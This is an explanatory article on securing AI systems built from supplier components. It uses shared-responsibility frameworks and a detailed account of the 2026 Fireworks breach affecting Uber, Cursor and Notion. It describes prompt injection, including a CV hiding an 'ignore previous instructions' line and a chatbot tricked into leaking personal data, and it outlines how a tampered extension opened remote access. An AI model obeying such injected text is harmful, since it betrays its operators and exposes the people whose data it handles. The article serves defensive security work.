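# Securing AI systems that an organisation only partly owns

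## What it means to own only part of an AI system

An organisation that uses AI rarely builds all of it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website typically rents the model from one company, reaches it through another company's cloud service, and adds only its own documents, accounts and settings. A *partly owned AI system* is one in which other organisations build, run or control some of the components. A *component* is any separable part, such as the model, a data store or a software library. The *customer* is the organisation that puts the system to use, and its security team has to protect the whole system. A *supplier* is any outside organisation that provides or runs a component. A supplier's own supplier is a *fourth party* if the customer has no contract with it.

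Businesses own only part of most AI systems they use, largely because of cost. Training a large language model is so expensive that most organisations get one from somebody else, "with little or no method of determining the risks", according to the *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with seven partner agencies covers customers ranging from those that provide only the training data and outsource everything else to those that develop their AI in-house. Even in-house developers often start from outside datasets and pre-trained models.

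### Four meanings of "own"

A company that says it owns its AI system may mean any of four things. Legal title is a right to a thing under law or contract, such as a customer's right to the documents it uploads. Operational control is the practical ability to change a component or switch it off. Visibility is the ability to see what the component does and what happens to the data inside it. Liability is the duty to answer for harm. A company usually has all four for a server in its own basement, so its security team rarely needs to tell them apart, but a customer of a partly owned system can easily have one without the others.

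An organisation can own the data in an AI system without controlling the machines that hold them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and that it encourages others to adopt. For systems that a contractor operates, NIST includes a contract clause that sets out who owns the data and requires the contractor to return the data and remove them from its own machines by a deadline. The clause establishes who may demand the data back, but it doesn't give the customer control of the contractor's servers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders took customer data and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access) from the AI hosting company Fireworks in October 2026. The customers still owned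 their data, but ownership did not prevent the theft.

A customer can also have a contractual right but no way to check whether the supplier respects it. Many AI hosts offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which the host promises never to store a prompt, the text that a user or program sends to the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Moore's employer, the industrial security company Dragos, planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any later use of it proved that somebody had read that prompt. The test revealed that attackers had been copying traffic inside three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them, according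 to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Some of the stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention flag. At one host, the thieves obtained requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that they copied traffic as it arrived, where a promise not to store data has no effect. The planted secrets prove only that the thieves copied the bait, but real customers' requests travelled alongside it, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

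Other losses in the same research did not involve a break-in. A Chinese AI lab, which Moore does not name, fetched the planted links from about two-thirds of the requests marked either for no data collection or for Zero Data Retention. One routing service, as The Hacker News also reported, forwarded part of its traffic to a marketplace of cheap sellers without telling any customers, so they had fourth parties they did not know about.

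Visibility without control is more common. For example, a supplier may announce that it will retire a model version in three months, and the customer cannot stop it.

Finally, an organisation can be liable for output it did not write. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger an answer that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The airline refused to honour the answer, the passenger sued, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay 812.02 dollars. The principle also covers services bought from suppliers. NIST writes that a customer who buys an outside service has "no direct control" over how the supplier implements the required safeguards, but that the customer's own officials remain responsible for managing the risk.

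### The parts of a system, and an invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's staff use an AI claims assistant. A policyholder reports a burst pipe and uploads the plumber's invoice. The assistant reads the invoice, looks up what the policy covers, drafts an assessment for a claims handler and updates the customer's record.

The *model* is the trained program that turns input text into output text. The insurer has no copy of it. A cloud provider operates the *serving platform*, the computers and software that run the model, receive each request and return the answer. CoSAI treats training a model, operating the serving software and running the physical machines as separate roles, which three different companies may fill. The insurer's own developers wrote the *application*, which consists of the screens, business rules and standing instructions that turn a general model into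 a claims assistant.

The assistant gets the policy terms from a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents that the application searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input. The insurer keeps this store itself. A *connector* is a software link between the assistant and another system. The most important one here can write to the insurer's customer database. The assistant is an *AI agent* because it takes actions through tools such as this connector. The insurer built it with an open-source agent framework, freely available code that passes the model's tool requests to the tools and returns the results to the model.

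The last part is an *evaluation tool*, which scores samples of the assistant's work for quality. The insurer uses an outside service for this and sends it *traces*, which are stored records of whole sessions, including prompts, outputs and tool calls. A trace of the burst-pipe claim contains the policyholder's name, address and invoice, so the service holds a copy of sensitive data.

| Component | Who has title | Who can change or stop it | What the insurer can see |
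|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model's developer | The developer; the insurer can pick among the versions on offer or stop using it | Its own prompts and the answers |
| Serving platform | The cloud provider | The provider; the insurer manages its own account settings | Whatever logs the provider makes available |
| Document store | The insurer | The insurer | The contents and the access records |
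| Agent framework | Its authors, who license it to anyone | The authors decide what goes into a release; the insurer decides which release to install | All of the code |
| Evaluation service | The service company, though the traces belong to the insurer | The service company; the insurer chooses what to send | Scores and reports, but not how the company stores the traces |
| Connector to the customer database | The insurer owns the database | The insurer, by withdrawing the connector's credential | Every change to a record, if the insurer logs it |

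The table has no column for liability because it would hardly vary between components. A policyholder whose claim goes wrong will complain to the insurer, whichever component failed. The insurer may then be able to seek compensation from a supplier, depending on their contract.

### Four hosting arrangements

How much a customer controls depends heavily on the *hosting arrangement*, which is how the customer gets access to the system. CoSAI distinguishes four arrangements and bases a shared responsibility model on them (a table of which party must secure which component).

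With a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the supplier runs everything from the hardware to the user interface. The customer decides who may use it and for what, which data to put in, and how to set the available options. The application developer controls even the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every session.

A managed platform, such as AWS Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, offers a catalogue of models and the computing power to run them. The customer chooses a model and builds its own application on it. The customer writes the system prompt and must supply most of the application's safety checks, but cannot inspect the model's internals.

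With an agent platform, the supplier also provides the engine that coordinates the agent's steps and a catalogue of tools and connectors. CoSAI's examples include LangChain Enterprise and CrewAI Enterprise. The customer defines the workflows, selects the tools and sets the rules for when a person must step in. CoSAI assigns the prompts that steer an agent's planning and tool use to the supplier, so a customer may be answerable for an agent partly guided by text the customer did not write.

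In the fourth arrangement, the customer runs the model, for instance by installing an openly available one such as Llama or Mistral on rented cloud machines. The cloud company still maintains the hardware and the network, but the customer is responsible for nearly everything above that, including serving software, safety filters and monitoring. Most organisations will never have more operational control than this. Their visibility is still limited, because even with all the model's files, they cannot tell from those files what data the developer trained it on.

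CoSAI acknowledges that few systems fit a single arrangement. The fictional insurer accesses its model through a managed platform, runs the agent framework itself and buys the evaluation service as a finished application, so it has to work out what it controls for each component.

### What established controls assume

Security teams can start from NIST's catalogue of controls, which gives a common foundation for managing risk to AI by methods similar to those for any other software, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. NIST is also writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. These were still in development in October 2026, when the project took the name used in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now, teams mostly have to adapt the controls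 themselves, starting with the access and knowledge that each control depends on.

An asset inventory is a list of everything the organisation has to protect. NIST's control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, calls for an inventory of all components within the system. The necessary details include software owners, version numbers and, for networked components, machine names and addresses. This assumes that the team can inspect the system. The insurer can record "hosted model, through cloud platform" and the version name it selected, but it does not know which machines answer its requests. However, NIST expects inventories only "to the extent feasible".

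Supplier assessment means examining a supplier's security before signing a contract and at intervals afterwards. It works only if the supplier answers honestly and knows the answer. The three hosting companies in Moore's research were unaware of their own breaches, so if they had answered a questionnaire truthfully that autumn, they would have reported no problem. Logging, or recording who did what and when, helps the team only if the records exist and the team can reach them. For a hosted component, the supplier decides what to record and how much to share.

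Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. To apply it, the team must be able to set permissions and define the task in advance, which is harder for an agent that chooses its own steps than for a payroll program. Patching means replacing faulty software with a corrected version, which is possible only if that version exists and the team can install it. Change control requires someone to review and approve each change before it takes effect. NIST calls for customers to require a system's developer to implement "only organization-approved changes". That is reasonable for a contractor building one system for one client, but a host like Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, cannot realistically wait for each of them to approve an update.

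Penetration testing is an authorised attack on one's own system to find its weak points. The tester needs permission, and the insurer cannot give permission to attack the cloud provider's servers. The tester also relies on being able to reproduce a weakness, but a model may refuse a request one day and comply with it the next. Incident response means detecting, containing and recovering from an attack. The team must be able to isolate the affected machines and preserve the evidence on them. If a supplier holds the data, the team needs the supplier's cooperation, and NIST warns that the laws where the data is stored may hinder a forensic investigation.

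Controls are still useful when an organisation owns only part of an AI system. Customers often rely on controls that the supplier operates, called *inherited controls*. If an inherited control is not good enough and the team cannot use the usual control, the team needs a *compensating control*, a substitute that lowers the same risk in another way.

### A flaw that no patch removes

The assumption behind patching does not hold at all for *prompt injection*, whoever runs the model. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model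 to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

To a security engineer, this problem resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site executes them. Developers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, so it never treats the user's text as a command. A language model instead receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, a word or part of a word at a time, so it has no internal boundary between them for a patch to repair.

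Developers can lower the odds of a successful prompt injection by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or by marking outside text as data. Filters that search for known phrases do less, because an attacker can keep rewording the same trick. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the same month, says more broadly that some weaknesses are inherent to a model or its training data, and so are difficult to mitigate even once found.

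A team can resolve an ordinary flaw by installing the supplier's fix and checking that the old attack fails. Moving to a model that better resists prompt injection reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and the size of the remaining risk depends on what the system can do. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The insurer's assistant reads the plumber's invoice, which is text from a stranger, and can write to the customer database, so in the worst case a stranger could edit customer records. The insurer cannot repair the model, but it issues the connector's credential and can decide which records that credential may change.

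## How one supplier's breach reached three customers

Customers of Fireworks, an AI hosting company, lost data in October 2026, and three of them, Uber, Cursor and Notion, have disclosed what happened. Each had entrusted Fireworks with something different, and the attackers reached each company's data by a different route.

### What the customers had handed over

*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Fireworks sells developers access to open AI models. Developers send requests to models running on Fireworks' service, so they don't need their own hardware. They can also train models there and run evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Fireworks may therefore hold a customer's datasets, partly trained models and the keys to the customer's other systems.

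Uber, the ride-hailing company, had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account that draws on Fireworks' bulletins and Uber's notices to US states. Lilly (2026) reported in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* that the environment held images of driver's licences, names, mailing addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Stan points out that it is unclear why a company that runs AI models had access to driver's licences.

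Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. According to *An update on our recent security incident*, published by Cursor, the company used Fireworks to run models and shared a collection of traces with it. The traces recorded coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on the editor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor was allowed to train models on them. Cursor kept the traces in a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, and gave Fireworks a key that let it read the bucket's contents but not change them.

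Notion makes software for shared notes and documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) lists two uses of Fireworks: serving open models inside Notion's product, and sorting users' AI chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows a business how its staff use AI. Fireworks received transcripts of the chats so that it could sort them.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
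|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has misused its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections to Fireworks |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder accessed personal information |
| 24 October | An intruder enters Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
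| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes wider findings; Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber dates its notice to the people affected |
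| 13 November | Cursor publishes its full account |

In the first break-in, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to reach the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often put keys in them. David writes that the variables in these jobs included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks also said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

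For a customer, the stolen keys were the urgent part of that bulletin. A key stored at Fireworks may open a system that Fireworks does not run, so a customer could lose data even if nobody had touched its files at Fireworks. The intruder had already taken Uber's data, reading the licence data two days before Fireworks published the bulletin. The bulletin came out on 9 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the case.

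The second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, Greig reported. The next day an intruder used that provider to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. The provider was a fourth party to Uber, Cursor and Notion. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day and says it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨.

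On 9 November Fireworks published a much longer list of losses. Intruders had accessed account and billing information, but not payment card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. They had also taken secrets, datasets and the weights of unfinished models (the numbers a model learns in training) from a limited set of accounts. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that steals and resells access to AI models.

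### Uber: the right credentials in the wrong hands

The intruder got into Uber's storage environment with Fireworks credentials that were still valid. Uber was monitoring the environment, but its alerts never fired, according to David. Uber learned of the intrusion only when Fireworks pointed it out on 9 October. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), based on the notice that Uber filed in California, reports that Uber then cut its data connections with the supplier and began an investigation. Four days later, the investigation concluded that the intruder had accessed personal information. The notice to the people affected is dated 10 November, 28 days after that finding. In it, Uber offers them free credit monitoring and says it has found no misuse of the data.

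Early reports put the number of people affected at about 7,870. Stan got that figure by adding the counts in Uber's notices to three states: 3,430 residents of South Carolina, 2,567 of Massachusetts and 1,873 of Rhode Island. Uber had also notified people in California and Illinois without giving a count, so Stan expected the total to rise. Two days later Lilly reported a nationwide figure of 149,346 from regulatory disclosures, about nineteen times the earlier sum. Anyone estimating a breach's size from state filings needs to check whether each filing counts the whole country or only that state's residents.

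Uber's monitoring failed because it treated anyone with the supplier's credentials as the supplier. Signs of forced entry, such as repeated wrong passwords, trigger many alerts, but an intruder with working credentials can get in without producing them.

Fireworks was best placed to prevent this theft. It lost the credentials, and it discovered the misuse and began containing it on 6 October, but stolen credentials still gave access to Uber's data on 7 October. If Fireworks had disabled them all within hours, or had warned Uber the same day, the data might have been safe. Either step is hard in the first hours of an investigation, when a company may not know which credentials the intruder has.

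Uber could have reduced the damage without Fireworks' help, because it built the environment and chose what to put there. An intruder cannot steal licence images that the supplier has no access to. Uber could also have made the credentials work only from Fireworks' own network, although that would not have stopped an intruder who was already inside it.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to a tampered extension

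Cursor's losses extended furthest beyond the original break-in. An attacker obtained the key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied traces from the shared bucket. Cursor had removed credentials from most of the traces before sharing them, but a few still contained some. The exposed credentials for outside services belonged to fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers.

<br>

The attacker used credentials from the traces to get into several online business tools that Cursor's staff used. The attacker found there archived source code, customer support records, emails and summaries of some conversations with coding agents. The support records included credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

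The material from Cursor's internal systems also contained a credential that gave write access to the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. This cache stores the copies of extensions, or code editor add-ons, that users download. On 29 October the attacker replaced copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with malicious versions. The malicious versions were available from about 2:27 a.m. until 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*.

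The tampered extension sent the attacker details about the user's computer, such as its name, operating system and public network address. It also added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer remotely, then tried to switch on remote login and connect to the attacker's server. On most computers the attempt failed, because the extension lacked administrator rights and the malicious code had errors. Removing the extension did not necessarily clean the machine, because the extension left behind separate scripts that retried the connection about once a minute. Cursor has since got the company hosting the attacker's server to take it offline.

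Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received the malicious version, based on how many requested the affected copies that day. It has not said how many computers the extension infected. Those users had no reason to suspect the download, which carried the name and identifier of Anthropic's real extension. Anthropic's own systems were untouched, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. The copy in Open VSX, the public catalogue from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions, was also clean. A check of Anthropic's systems or Open VSX would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker changed only the copies that Cursor distributed.

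Cursor had assumed that the traces contained no credentials, which proved slightly wrong, and that a read-only key could do little harm. Such a key cannot be used to alter files, but anyone who finds a password in one of them can use it elsewhere. In this case, read access to old training data led to the ability to change software on other people's computers.

Fireworks could have prevented the attack by keeping the key safe, but Cursor could have stopped it at any later step by searching the traces for credentials before sharing them, deleting users' credentials from support records, or checking the cached extensions against the originals. Cursor largely accepts this, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It has since begun to scan its code and other internal data for stray credentials. Where its suppliers allow it,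 Cursor has also restricted the networks from which a credential will work.

The fictional insurer is similarly exposed through the traces it sends to its evaluation service. If a tool call recorded the database connector's credential in a trace, someone who stole that trace from the service could edit customer records without going through the model.

### Notion: the second message was the serious one

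Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, 27 days after discovering the misuse of its credentials. It reported that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion investigated and found only synthetic data created for testing. Notion still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.

On 6 November Fireworks wrote again to say that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Two days later it gave Notion the final dataset, and Notion found real chat transcripts from the Insights feature in it. Notion informed the affected customers the next day.

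The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where a team keeps its documents. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the chats had no label linking them to their author or workspace, and the transcripts left out the results of tool calls, such as information the AI had fetched from elsewhere while answering. This limits the harm, but people tend to type names and business details into a chat, and sometimes passwords. Notion therefore advises affected customers to treat everything in the transcripts as exposed and to replace any credentials their staff pasted into a chat during the period.

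杨 reports that Fireworks has so far found no evidence that anyone obtained live prompts or answers, which its model-serving product does not store by default. The investigation continues, but even if that finding holds, it offers little reassurance to Notion's customers. Notion's transcripts also consisted of prompts and answers, but they had reached Fireworks as a dataset uploaded for a sorting job, so the default of not storing live requests did not cover them.

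The breach disproved the assumption that data handed over for a minor background task needs little protection. To produce usage statistics, Insights put copies of users' conversations in another company's storage. Only Fireworks could have kept the intruders out. Notion could have reduced what they found, for instance by having each batch of transcripts deleted once Fireworks had sorted it, although Notion's advisory does not say how long Fireworks kept the transcripts or whether Notion could set that period.

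Disconnecting quickly was sensible, but it probably came too late to prevent the theft. Both known break-ins took place in October, so the intruders would already have had their copy of the transcripts by 3 November. An earlier warning would have helped Notion's customers more, since they could have replaced exposed passwords sooner. Notion waited a month to hear that customer data might be involved if the transcripts were stolen in the first break-in, or 13 days if they were stolen in the second.

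### What nobody has explained

By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how it lost the first set of internal credentials, according to David. An employee may have fallen for a fake login page, or someone may have left a password in code, and those mistakes need different remedies. Until the company explains, customers deciding whether to return can't judge whether it has fixed the cause.

It is also unclear whether all three cases came from the same intrusion. Uber's loss must have come from the first break-in, because it happened 17 days before the second. Cursor's key could have been stolen in either. The first bulletin described the theft of keys that customers had stored at Fireworks, which is consistent with Cursor's case, but Cursor says only that Fireworks exposed the key. It does not say when the key was stolen or when its own monitoring detected the attacker, after which it disabled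 the key. The attacker went through several systems between the bucket and the marketplace, which might suggest that they started early, but the five days from 24 to 29 October could have been enough.

Notion does not say which break-in exposed its transcripts. Knowing which break-in led to the theft of customers' datasets might settle the question, but news reports disagree. Claims Journal ties that theft to the early October break-in, while Greig lists datasets among the losses after describing the second break-in.

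The motive doesn't show whether one group was responsible, either. Fireworks attributes the first break-in to a group that resells access to AI models. A tampered extension that opens developers' computers to remote login is a roundabout way to do that, unless the group was looking for more keys. Greig cites Google researchers who found that some groups in this trade only break in and then pass the access to others who sell it, so several groups may have used what Fireworks lost. David compared the companies' statements and found none that confirmed the incidents were a single intrusion.

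If the first break-in accounts for all three cases, replacing the stolen credentials removes most of the danger to Fireworks' other customers. If the second exposed Notion's chats, those customers also depend on the security of a cloud provider they did not choose, and new credentials at Fireworks would not reduce that risk.

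## Listing the components and assigning responsibility

A customer that hears of a breach like the one at Fireworks has to work out quickly which of its data and credentials the supplier held, and who in its own organisation should act. This is hard to do from scratch during an incident, so the security team should already have an inventory of the AI systems in use and a table showing who must secure each part of them.

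### Finding the AI that people already use

A list of only the systems that the security team approved will be incomplete, because employees also paste work into public chatbots and departments buy AI subscriptions without asking anyone. Security teams call this *shadow AI*. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for finding it, and suggests monitoring the network for traffic to AI services and checking departments' spending for subscriptions. But network monitoring misses a claims handler who uses a chatbot on a personal phone, and spending records miss free accounts. Asking staff can reveal some of this use, provided that they don't fear punishment for an honest answer.

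AI also arrives inside software that the company already has. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI* reports that when organisations are asked who answers for the results of their AI, one of the three most common replies is "we don't use AI", although many of the software licences they already hold include it. An added AI feature may involve no new purchase, and its traffic goes to a familiar supplier, so neither of CoSAI's searches is likely to reveal it. The team has to check its existing software product by product, and check again when suppliers release new versions.

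CoSAI advises customers to decide in advance when a casually used tool should become a formal system, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data are and how much the business depends on it. Suppose the fictional insurer finds that one handler polishes letters in a public chatbot, while a whole team uses the same chatbot to summarise policyholders' medical reports. A rule against including names may be enough for the letters, but the medical reports need an approved system, because the team will keep summarising them whether or not it has one.

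### Tracing components, data and credentials

For each system it finds, the team lists every component, its version, its supplier and the person inside the company who looks after it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to identify subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Usually the team can only do this by asking each supplier which other companies it relies on, and the answer goes out of date whenever the supplier changes its hosting provider.

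The next step is to draw the data flows. Each arrow on the diagram shows data moving from one component to another and is labelled with what the data are, who can read them at the destination and how long they stay there. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, gives an example from his work as a security consultant of an application that runs on Cloudflare's servers and sends its prompts through Cloudflare's monitoring service to Anthropic. By his count, each prompt passes through at least three separate supplier environments, each with its own rules on storage, logging and access, and most companies have never mapped the route.

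Chuvala also warns against confusing a promise not to train on data with a promise not to keep it. Anthropic does not by default train on data that businesses send through its API, but he writes that it typically retains the data for thirty days for safety and security review. A label reading "not used for training" would therefore omit the thirty days during which an intruder could find the data.

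At the insurer, the policyholder sends the plumber's invoice to the application, which sends the invoice's text to the cloud provider's serving platform. The draft assessment comes back the same way. Later, the application sends a trace of the whole session to the evaluation service. This last arrow would be easy to leave out because the claims handler has finished by then and never sees the transfer. Notion's chat transcripts reached Fireworks through a similar background task.

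The credentials need their own register. It should cover keys that the customer has issued to suppliers, such as the one Fireworks used to read Cursor's storage bucket, and keys that the customer has stored with suppliers, such as those in the settings of Fireworks' evaluation jobs. It should also cover keys that suppliers have issued to the customer, because a thief with the insurer's platform key could run models at the insurer's expense. Each entry records what the credential gives access to, whether it allows changes or only reading, which networks it works from, when it expires and who can disable it. The register must leave out the secrets themselves, so that someone who steals it can't use them.

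A register that listed Cursor's key only as read-only would have made the key look harmless. Each entry should therefore also list what someone could read using the credential, including any further credentials.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists a program's components, including the components of those components. It is mainly useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, because a team with complete lists can search them for the library's name. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US cyber defence agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries, sets a high standard, under which readers should be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the list does not contain the flawed component.

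An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and services to the list. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) recommends fifty entries, none of them mandatory. Ten describe the document itself, such as its author, date and digital signature. Nine cover the system as a whole, including its data flows and whether anyone uses its data to improve a model. Thirteen cover each model and ten each dataset. The remaining eight cover the underlying software and hardware, security measures and performance. The working group considered an entry for how independently the system acts, but left it out. No entry lists credentials either, so an AIBOM cannot replace the register.

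An AIBOM must be machine-readable, since a large company may have thousands of components. CISA identifies two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange). Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which covers machine learning models and online services as well as ordinary software. A sample entry from CycloneDX for a text-to-speech model lists the earlier model it was built on, its architecture type, its training dataset and its input and output formats. Choosing between the formats need not delay the work. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, a manual for a commercial product, describes exporting the same model record in either format.

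The harder problem is that a customer of a hosted model cannot fill in much of the form. The table compares the insurer's hosted model with an open model that the insurer might download and run.

| Entry | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Name and developer | Known | Known |
| Version | The label shown on the cloud platform | The label on the release |
| Hash of the model file | Unknown | The insurer calculates it |
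| Size and architecture | Whatever the developer publishes | Usually clear from the files |
| Training data | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Licence or terms | Known | Known |
| Hardware it runs on | Mostly unknown | The type of machine the insurer rents |
| Data flows to and from the model | The insurer draws them | The insurer draws them |

A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, which in practice changes if anyone alters the file at all. The G7 group tells anyone without access to the file to enter "unknown". A missing hash matters more than most gaps in the list because the insurer can recalculate the hash of a downloaded model to confirm that it is running the same model it tested. If the model is hosted, the insurer has only the supplier's version label. Even if the supplier published a hash, the insurer would have no file to compare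 it with.

CISA wants authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. If the insurer writes the AIBOM, the entry for the hosted model's training data is "unknown". If the model's developer writes it and leaves out the same information, the correct entry is "withheld". CISA notes that a customer may treat a list with essential details withheld as incomplete. Suppliers may also change hosted software so often that a new list for every version would overwhelm both them and their customers. CISA leaves that problem for future guidance, though it suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically.

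### From the cloud to five layers

An inventory identifies each supplier, but not what the supplier has to do. The usual tool for assigning that work is the shared responsibility model, which comes from cloud computing. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that a company with its own data centre has to secure everything in it, and that some of this work passes to the provider when the company moves to the cloud. In the early years of cloud computing, neither side was sure who was to blame for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*. The industry settled on a division in which the provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, while each customer secures its own data, user accounts, settings and applications.

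Microsoft adapted this division to AI by splitting a system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model. The application layer contains the user interface and any plugins and data connections. The usage layer covers how people use the system, including access rights, staff training and rules on data. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft is responsible for the whole application stack of a finished application such as Copilot. Customers who build on its Azure AI platform share responsibility with Microsoft for the design, tuning and integration of models.

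Three layers suit a company like Microsoft that supplies both the platform and the models on it. They fit the insurer less well, because its cloud provider and its model's developer are different companies. CoSAI's May 2026 framework adds separate layers for the model's developer and for data. It also widens the usage layer to include the rules of regulated industries such as banking and health care. The framework places eight roles in the five layers.

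| Layer | What it covers | Roles | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policy, training, compliance with industry rules | Users; governance staff | Claims handlers; risk and security staff |
| Information | Which data the system may use, keep and pass on | Data provider | The insurer |
| Application | Interface, instructions, connectors, safety checks | Application developer; agent platform or framework provider | The insurer's developers; the agent framework's authors |
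| Platform | Machines and the software that serves the model | Platform provider; model-serving operator; agent platform or framework provider | The cloud provider |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model developer | The model's developer |

One organisation can fill several roles, as the insurer does. The evaluation service fits none of these roles well, because the assistant would run without it. The simplest solution is to treat the service as a separate finished application with five layers of its own.

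CoSAI's central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one *accountable party*, the organisation or role that must answer for the task being done. Other parties may do the work or help with it. For example, CoSAI expects the cloud provider to operate the system that checks users' identities, but holds the customer accountable for who gets access. The rule is meant to stop the common pattern of shifting blame after an incident, where the model's developer blames the settings, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

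### A chatbot that gives away personal data

CoSAI illustrates the rule with an attack on a customer service chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot reveals personal information from a connected database.

In the model provider layer, the model's developer is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such an attack and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' processes separate so that the attack can't spread through the infrastructure. In the application layer, the chatbot's developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for the information layer, where it should have classified the data by sensitivity and decided which data the chatbot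 could use. It is also responsible for the business and usage layer, where it should have had a plan for responding to the incident.

Assigning one accountable party to each component still leaves four parties answering for one incident. This is less tidy than CoSAI's summary suggests, but more useful than looking for a single culprit, because each party has a different repair to make. The model's developer can reduce the weakness and describe it, but probably can't remove it. The surest repair is in the application layer, since a chatbot with no access to personal records cannot reveal them. A company that builds its own chatbot is responsible for that repair.

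### The insurer's table, row by row

Below is a first draft of the insurer's table, based on its inventory. Most of the assignments follow CoSAI's lists of tasks. The table names roles inside the company because assigning a task to "the insurer" would not make any particular person responsible for it. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, by Wickey Wang, similarly argues that the people who build an AI workflow make some of the most consequential decisions, and that a table hides this when it merges them into "the enterprise".

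| Task | Layer | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what staff may use the assistant for, and train them | Business and usage | Head of claims |
| Find unapproved AI tools | Information | Security team |
| Decide which customer data the assistant may use | Information | Head of claims |
| Decide how long the evaluation service keeps traces | Information | **Nobody** |
| Remove credentials and unneeded personal data from traces | Information | **Nobody** |
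| Write the standing instructions and business rules | Application | Lead developer |
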